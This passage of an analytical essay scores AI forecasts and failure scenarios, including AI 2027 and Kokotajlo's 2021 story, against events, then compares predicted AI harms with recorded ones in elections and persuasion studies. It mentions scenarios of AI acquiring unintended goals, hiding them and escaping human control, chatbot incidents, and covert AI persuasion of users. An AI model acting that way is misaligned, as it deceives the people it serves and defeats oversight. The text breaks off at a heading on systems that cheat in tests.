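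Judging the survey by this task alone would be unfair, because a forecast of 50% by 2050 allows for an earlier date and this is the most spectacular of the 39 tasks. A proper score would include every task whose forecast date has passed and every task that machines still can't do.

More recent forecasters did better, but still not well. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a similar question in August and September 2025, just after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and a 20% chance that it would do so by 2030 (Aigazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*). AI did so about a year after the survey.

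Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, had earlier found a rare chance to bet against each other on the Olympiad. They disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, which is also much of the difference between Christiano's gradual failure stories and Yudkowsky's abrupt ones. They looked for a prediction on which their views would differ and settled on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his estimate as about 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

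Yudkowsky was closer, with a likelihood ratio of at least 2. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. This is modest evidence from a bet that took more than three years to resolve, and both men had thought the gold unlikely. The result also has little bearing on which of their failure stories is more probable, since AI could improve quickly and still take influence from humans gradually.

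### Parties, weddings and theorems

Benchmarks leave out most of what people do all day, and in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, tried to forecast some of it. For each of five kinds of activity, Cotra chose an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, Cotra scored all ten with help from two AI models on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

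| | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a new strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
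| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the forecasts look well calibrated if we only count how many tasks AI completed. They implied that it would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one.

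A numerical forecast from the same January post on Planned Obsolescence fits Cotra's own verdict better. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 154 at the time, and Cotra expected it to reach 169 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a record of 174. With seven weeks left in the year, the score had already risen a third more than Cotra had forecast.

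Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too fast. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of events at 70% to 90% of that in *AI 2027*.

AI exceeded Cotra's expectations most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It was furthest from being able to manage the wedding, where caterers change their minds and mistakes on the day can't be undone. Cotra notes that tasks which are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, so forecasters who choose such tasks will see faster progress than there is in general. An AI takeover would be more like the wedding, because it would need a long plan that depends on other people's behaviour, with few chances to practise.

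Cotra also gave a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI during 2026, and did not think the early milestones should automatically raise such estimates.

### Whether missing capability means missing harm

The tournament's forecasters thought that more capable AI would be more dangerous. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. By this reasoning, anyone who expected AI capability to advance more slowly than it has should raise their estimate of disaster.

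But the same figures show that the benchmark misses can settle only part of the disagreement. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it. Most of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do and how people would respond, and scores on mathematics tests contain almost no information about either.

The result is similar for Carlsmith's six premises. Only the first, that the dangerous kind of AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070, is purely about capability. He gave it 65%. Raising that to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged increases his original overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%.

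The other premises might change too, however, because researchers would have less time to learn how to build AI safely if it arrived decades early. Also raising the probability of the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 60% would bring the total to about 12%. Soares's conditions for survival included at least 20 years to prepare, and the mathematical forecasts alone were off by more than that.

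Harm also requires steps that no benchmark measures, and people can block some of them. The experts in the first biology study estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25%. They estimated that protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would lower that risk to 0.4%. Practical lab work was an obstacle even without such policies. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI that could outscore virologists still mostly failed at it.

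That obstacle may not last. The trial used models from mid-2025, and judging by revenue, capable models have since spread much faster than forecasters expected. Companies and individuals were paying for AI at nearly twice the rate that an enthusiastic group of forecasters had predicted, which is also evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in the real world.

The superforecasters were the least accurate group on the tournament's AI benchmarks and the most accurate on the laboratory trial. A general tendency to expect less to happen than others do could explain both results, because forecasters with that tendency will be wrong when a new ability appears early and right when it turns out not to help much. The same tendency would produce a very low estimate of AI catastrophe, whatever the real danger was. To learn whether it makes such estimates more accurate,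 researchers would need resolved forecasts of harm itself, such as deaths, financial losses or systems that escaped their operators' control. These tournaments and surveys have so far produced almost none for AI.

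## Detailed AI scenarios scored against events

When a failure story gives dates for its steps, readers can check the early steps while the ending is still years away. The two most closely checked scenarios both come from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a research group.

### How a story becomes a score

One scoring method comes from Arb, a research firm that used it on the old predictions of futurists such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The grader turns each checkable statement into a separate claim and gives it two ratings:

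- Correctness is 0 for a claim that is clearly wrong, 1 for an ambiguous claim or a near miss, and 2 for one that is clearly right.
- Difficulty is 1 for something generally known at the time, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculation that follows a trend, 4 for a claim that goes beyond the trend or is oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on.

The grader multiplies the two to get a "smartness" score between 0 and 10, then averages it over all the claims. This rewards bold guesses. A guess of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of being right averages 0.25 × 2 × 5 = 2.5 points, while a correct statement of something everybody knew gets 2.

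Three passages from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in August 2021, show how much a score depends on the grader. In one sentence, he predicts that the largest AI models of 2023 will have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. A grader could count that as one claim or four. If three of the four parts were right, the sentence would score 1 as a single near miss, or an average of 1.5 as four claims.

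Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 nobody would train a "substantially bigger" model than the year before. An evaluator in 2025 listed this among his most impressive hits. Collier (2026) counts it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo also wrote that by 2024 "the hype begins to fade" and that chatbots gain new users more slowly. The evaluator thought this was one of his worst errors, but a reader replied that it seemed completely right.

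The evaluator marked 7 of the 16 claims about 2024 as right. If these two predictions count as one claim each, a grader who sided with Kokotajlo on both would have marked 8 as right, and one who sided against him would have marked 6.

### Thirty-five claims about 2022 to 2024

*What 2026 looks like* was published more than a year before ChatGPT and describes each year from 2022 to 2026. The 2025 evaluation covered the first three years. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grades, relying mostly on intuition and occasionally searching the web.

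| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total as printed | 35 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| Total of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The printed totals of 19 right, 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong add up to 33 claims, not 35. The yearly rows add up to 19, 9 and 7, but those figures give an average correctness of 1.34, and the evaluator reported 1.43. Totals of 21, 8 and 6 would fit both the reported average and the 35 claims. The evaluator changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, so the table may mix old and new grades. Depending on which totals are correct, between 54% and 60% of the claims were right.

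The share of the story's claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Every claim graded wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, meaning that it went beyond what experts already believed in 2021.

The evaluator thought Kokotajlo's specific technical claims did better than his claims about society, but did not count the two separately. Kokotajlo was right that AI revenue would soon cover the cost of training, and nearly right about the computing power used for the largest training run. He was wrong that a wave of new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

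The evaluator also had an AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade the story's claims about 2022 and 2023. Its correctness ratings differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 2. Two careful people would probably disagree less, because the model had no web access and its training data ended in October 2023. The model found two predictions the evaluator had overlooked, but it also graded a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already passed.

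### The missing wave of propaganda

In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said events had followed his story more closely than he expected. He had predicted that language models would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that several copies would then work together in "bureaucracies", much like today's teams of AI agents. He had also called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He said he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be after each advance, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

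Kokotajlo was wrong about propaganda, the part of his 2021 story that most resembles an AI failure story. In the story, companies and political movements use AI to persuade people and censor opponents. By 2026 this has split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. Some of the split did happen, as Elon Musk bought Twitter and people with different politics moved to Truth Social or Bluesky. But Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of this required AI.

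Collier notes that many people in 2021 expected a flood of AI misinformation, including some who were otherwise sceptical about AI. This makes it a rare failure story that was widely judged plausible and whose predicted date has arrived. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this", but he was not certain. The effect might be negligible, or it might be as large as he predicted but unnoticed, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. AI can be persuasive, so the technology was not the obvious obstacle.

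Kokotajlo's best explanation is that he misjudged a political trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to moderate content in ways that favoured the left, and he assumed that they would continue and that conservatives would build their own platforms in response. Instead, the companies pulled back, and some changed sides. This reversal, when the technical trends he relied on had continued, fits the evaluator's impression that the social claims were weaker.

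### Whether writing a story exposes its gaps

Kokotajlo argues that people should write scenarios as well as answer ordinary forecasting questions. Writing out every step may expose a plot hole that can't be fixed, or show that a future the writer had dismissed makes sense. Two people who argue about a "fast takeoff" may also learn from each other's stories that they mean different things by it. Writing a story also leads its author to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. Kokotajlo began to wonder how chatbots would talk about their own feelings only when he reached that part of his story, and chatbots from different companies now give noticeably different answers about their feelings.

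Kokotajlo's own errors show the limits of this argument. He expected AI agents to learn by playing games such as Diplomacy, and assistants in 2026 to play video games with their users. Companies trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research instead. Processing video for a game is very expensive and would bring in little revenue, and Kokotajlo said he should have done some rough arithmetic on the business case. Writing the story didn't reveal this problem, because writers find only the gaps they think to check. Koehler's review also found that explaining how something could happen makes people more confident that it will.

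### AI 2027 and its authors' own grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo's second scenario, follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. Unreliable AI agents appear in 2025, AI takes over much of the coding in early 2026, and China concentrates its AI effort in mid-2026. In 2027, AI begins to do AI research by itself and advances to superintelligence within months. In one ending, people slow down in time, and in the other they race on and lose control.

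The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later, so they thought events would more likely than not run slower than the story.

In February 2026 they graded the 2025 part. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of events against the story, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The overall pace was about 65%. Some of the predictions behind that figure, and one qualitative prediction, were:

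| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted 13-point rise to 85%. The forecast looks closer if 74.5 is scored as 88% of 85, but that counts the 72% already reached at the start. The result for how long a coding task AI can handle also depends on the comparison used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

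The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, and the group averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate. This gives a pace between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a higher pace, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Their lowest score was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its own development. The blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and noted that it had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than the group had believed.

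Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose they thought AI already made research 1.3 times as fast and predicted a rise to 1.6, but the true figure rose from 1.1 to 1.35. It finished only 0.05 above their supposed starting point, which is 17% of the predicted rise. Yet it actually grew by 0.25, or 83% of the predicted rise. Both percentages are correct, but the first is the one to use for judging whether events are on schedule, and the second for judging how quickly things are changing.

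AI Futures Project judged most qualitative claims to be on track. Personal-assistant agents had struggled to find users, as in the story, and coding agents had begun to change programmers' work. But some claims were easy to get right. For example, the group acknowledged that a long passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

Few of the 2025 claims were about danger, and their grades are the most open to dispute. In the story, by late 2025 AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The group graded this claim as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models to a higher risk category. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stricter safeguards. The laboratory trial described earlier supports the objection, since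 novices with AI did no better than novices without it, although the trial tested practical work rather than design.

The story also has no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. The group named the "MechaHitler" episode involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as a possible counterexample. They had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour.

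### Outsiders check the same story

Some outside graders were more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the story placed by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, so the story's first five months took six, about 83% of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench prediction failed badly over the same months, so the two verdicts differ mainly in the weight given to a missed numerical prediction.

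An independent tracker followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and, in the spring of 2026, sorted them as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker's headline result, 27 of the 53 (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were only emerging or not yet testable raises this to 27 of 31 (87%).

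In the tracker, predictions about security, safety and government also tended to come true early, while predictions about AI's abilities lagged. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. The tracker matched the model with an AI that appears in the story in early 2027, which makes the event most of a year early.

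The same event can also count as a few months late. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with an earlier sentence in which an AI of late 2025 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Finding vulnerabilities is both an ability and a risk, so the claim that risks came before abilities depends partly on which of the two the grader counts it as.

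FutureSearch's forecasters studied the group's models before publication and found the scenario far-fetched. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay AI that outperforms the best programmers until about 2032. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to events. For example, the American military had signed contracts with leading AI companies, and Anthropic had kept its most capable model from the public.

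Some of these matches are loose. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs in May 2027 because others suspect them of disloyalty. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the American defence secretary labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused some of the government's terms. That was a dispute between a company and a customer, and a judge blocked the label. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right. Readers who look back through a long story for parallels with real events will nearly always find some.

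FutureSearch changed its mind about how believable the story was far more than about when the central event would happen. It moved its forecast for that event from 2032 to 2031, and still thought the story's date of March 2027 unlikely.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The pace of 70% to 90% given earlier comes from the group's second grading, in August 2026. Part of the rise from 65% came from removing old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. Removing them is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the new figure a poor record of the story's accuracy, because such a record should include failed predictions for 2025.

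*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged the early-2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", mostly inaccurate. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority, although its models were roughly as far behind as in the story. In the story, the leading company had also secured itself against top criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The update doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had done so, since neither was secure against current AI agents.

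The largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey the group had chosen as a measure showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better one. A commenter replied that the prediction was wrong in substance too, and that the group's impression of growing interest came from the kind of people they talk to. Kokotajlo agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey over his impression. It is hard to justify replacing a measure after an unwelcome result unless the replacement was chosen beforehand.

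By November the group thought events had moved ahead of the story on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which implies a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 from AI.

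The result also surprised the group, whose most aggressive model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance under three months earlier. The group's forecasts had moved away from its own story during 2025 and then back towards it. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 by August. Revisions this large make it hard to treat any single grading as settled.

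*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reached nearly the opposite verdict eleven days after the November update. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on the length of tasks their AI can complete with 80% success in real work inside the companies. The corresponding task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 111 puts AI more than two years behind the scenario.

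The two verdicts can both be true because they measure different things. The scenario's task lengths are extrapolated from results on tidy test problems, and real research is messier. AI that can't finish long tasks alone might still greatly speed up the people who supervise it. But in the story, AI eventually does the research without people, and Naam's figures are evidence against that step even if the acceleration is real.

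Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction in which they revised their forecast but puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%.

### Other forecasters on the same scale

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes a similar argument, predicting human-level AI by 2027 and superintelligence soon after. A mid-2026 scorecard reduces the essay to eight predictions, of which three were on track, one was wrong, two were still open and two were too early to judge. The three on track concerned AI's performance at office work, the growth in computing power and the scale of investment.

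Aschenbrenner's one failed prediction was that open-source models would fade. Instead, free Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones. One reader replied that this was still far behind, and the best models had indeed stayed private. The scorecard used the broader reading of the prediction because Aschenbrenner's policy argument depends on it. He wanted governments to lock down AI companies' secrets so that America could keep a lasting lead, and a few months is not a lasting lead. This miss may therefore be better evidence about the essay's conclusions than the three successes are.

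The scorecard also states in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the prediction about open-source models would become open again if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations of models. The independent tracker of *AI 2027* does the same for the status of each of its 53 predictions. But the scorecard's overall result still depends on which eight predictions it includes. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion, and by March 2026 the most generous estimate was $60 billion. The scorecard mentions this shortfall but doesn't include it among the eight.

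Arb's method allows a rough comparison with a much older forecaster:

| | How far ahead | Average correctness (0–2) | Average smartness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 36 years on average | 0.82 | 2.50 |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 story | about 1 to 3 years | 1.43 | 3.37 |

The difference in time span may explain most of the gap. In the yearly table, Kokotajlo's average correctness falls from 1.67 for 2022 to 1.40 for 2023 and 1.13 for 2024. At that rate, his claims about 2025 would average about 0.85, hardly better than Asimov's. Three years are too few to establish a trend. Kokotajlo's discussion with Collier suggests that his later chapters were more accurate than this rate implies, but the two didn't grade each claim.

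Asimov also earned credit for harder claims than Kokotajlo did. The average difficulty of the credited claims, calculated as smartness divided by correctness, was about 3.0 for Asimov and 2.4 for Kokotajlo.

A regular series of predictions is a better comparison than a famous essay because all its successes and failures stay on record. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own annual forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a score of 57% if partial hits get half credit. The same calculation gives Kokotajlo's 2021 story 67% to 71%, although he was forecasting up to three years ahead instead of one. The report's forecasts have no difficulty ratings, so nobody can tell whether he was more skilful or made safer claims.

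Forecasters who didn't write stories mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite error from *AI 2027*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts somewhat less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it would have prepared a reader for the past year and a half better than a forecast of slow progress.

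### What early accuracy says about the ending

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own work, but they were harsher than the September 2025 check, and readers can challenge individual grades in the public comments. Fame is a more serious source of bias than self-grading, as it was with Shell's scenarios. People still read *What 2026 looks like* because it did well, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the new scenario's co-authors, presented that scenario partly by recalling the old one's success.

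The best story's score is less impressive when more people were writing. Suppose every writer has the same expected correctness of 1.0, and luck gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The best of ten stories would score about 1.3 on average, and the best of a hundred about 1.5, so Kokotajlo's 1.43 would stand out among ten stories but not among a hundred. Other people wrote future histories in 2021, including at Kokotajlo's own workshop, and somebody could grade them all by Arb's method.

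Rival stories would help with *AI 2027* too. The group planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and Kokotajlo asked at least one critic for a detailed account of the next few years. He warned that without one, they would each be tempted to interpret events in their own favour. Most sceptics have instead published objections, which have no timeline to check against events.

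If a story's early steps were likely anyway, seeing them all happen is little evidence for its ending. By the chain rule, once the early steps have happened, the probability of the whole story is its original probability divided by the probability of those steps. Suppose a reader gave the whole of *AI 2027* a 2% chance. If the reader thought the early steps were 80% likely, seeing them happen raises that chance only to 2.5%. If the reader thought they were 10% likely, it rises to 20%. Readers who in 2025 found even the parts about 2025 and 2026 incredible should therefore change their minds the most if those parts come true.

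One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories: AI improves steadily until early 2027, then suddenly takes over most office work. The first can come true without the second. Kokotajlo similarly says that the 2021 story covered a few advances, from models that predict text to agents that carry out tasks, while *AI 2027* also needs AI that learns continuously, new kinds of model and an explosive acceleration of research. When Collier asked how much his record should raise her trust in the later parts, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

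Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower change make much the same predictions until AI is close to human ability at everything. If so, the early results have a likelihood ratio near 1 and can't show who is right. Lifland disagreed, expecting useful evidence to appear earlier, and METR's estimate of the acceleration is the best candidate for such evidence so far. But that estimate concerns only how fast AI improves. The ending where people lose control also requires the AI to acquire goals its makers did not intend and hide them successfully, and no scorecard includes grades for those steps.

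## Predicted AI failures compared with recorded ones

AI has now caused or contributed to enough harm to allow a comparison between the failures experts predicted and the ones that happened. The predictions have to come from lists written in advance. Someone who starts from today's failures can usually find a person who foresaw each one, and hindsight bias will make the failures look more foreseeable than they were.

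### Three lists of dangers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 kinds of deliberate attack. The list grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It included scam e-mails tailored to each victim, automated searches for software flaws, fabricated videos of political leaders and personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts. Some entries came with a short story. In one, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips among a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The examples had no probabilities and were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". They illustrated what might happen if nobody developed adequate defences.

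In February 2019, researchers at University College London ran a two-day workshop at which 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government ranked crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Working in small groups, they rated each crime for the harm it would do, the criminal's gain, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers put the ratings on a common scale and combined them:

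concern = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + gain)

A crime therefore ranked high only if it seemed both feasible and damaging. Imitating people with fake audio or video came first. The others in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

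AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the one that compared question wordings, also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues give the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme". The top five were:

- false information, such as deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people): 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%
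- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- worse economic inequality: 71%

None of the lists measures plausibility alone. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it seems likely or because it would be terrible. The London participants put AI-written fake reviews in their lowest group because each campaign would do little damage, even though people were already faking reviews by hand. A low rank doesn't mean that experts found a story hard to believe. A high rank in London is more informative about plausibility, because a crime had to look feasible under the formula to get one.

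### Disinformation in elections

All three lists featured false information prominently, and elections around the world in 2024 tested that fear. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

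A year later, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation meaningfully affected election results in 2024. Stockwell gives two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*: there was little AI disinformation compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that the institute confirmed only 16 viral cases during Britain's general election and 11 in the European elections it studied. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount.

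For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his voice to speak to voters. They estimated that, for each deceptive case, someone could have made similar material without AI for at most a few hundred dollars. In an American collection of false claims about the election, "cheap fakes" such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos were seven times as common as AI content.

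When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan correctly predicted that no wave of misinformation would follow. They argued that the hard part of an influence campaign is getting people to see the material, and that AI doesn't make this easier. Their forecast deserves more credit than general scepticism about AI would, because it identified the step at which the story would fail.

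One event in 2024 looked much like the predictions. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. But AI did not drive the major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, such as the claims about people eating pets.

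American campaigns used AI far more in 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker, 2026: *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). The Republicans then lost heavily, and James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won a Senate seat in Texas (Javaid, 2026: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

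Election results can't measure the advertisements' effect, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness among the open questions. Even so, if AI were as powerful a weapon as Jourová described, its effects should have been clearer after spending rose more than 2,700-fold, although better tracking may explain part of that rise.

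### Persuasive when people listen

AI has had a small effect on elections even though its arguments are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters in written conversations about British policies. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a fundraising test, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

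AI won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

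Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to one. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

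| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot never raised basic income with 40% of the users in the covert group, even though the researchers paid people to chat, chose a topic that was easy to bring up and added economic news to the site. If the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. Passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

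For AI to swing an election, four things must happen: AI makes persuasive material cheaply, people use it in politics, it reaches voters who might change their minds, and enough of them do. The evidence supports the first two steps and gives reason to doubt the other two. Kokotajlo's forecast of a wave of AI propaganda also got the technical steps right and went wrong on the later ones. The 2018 list in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described "hyper-personalised" campaigns, a detail that also looks doubtful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on whether tailoring a message to the reader helps much, and stronger evidence that packing it with facts does.

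These results don't show that covert persuasion is harmless. A one-point shift would decide some close elections, and the experiment's margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

### Systems that cheat in tests

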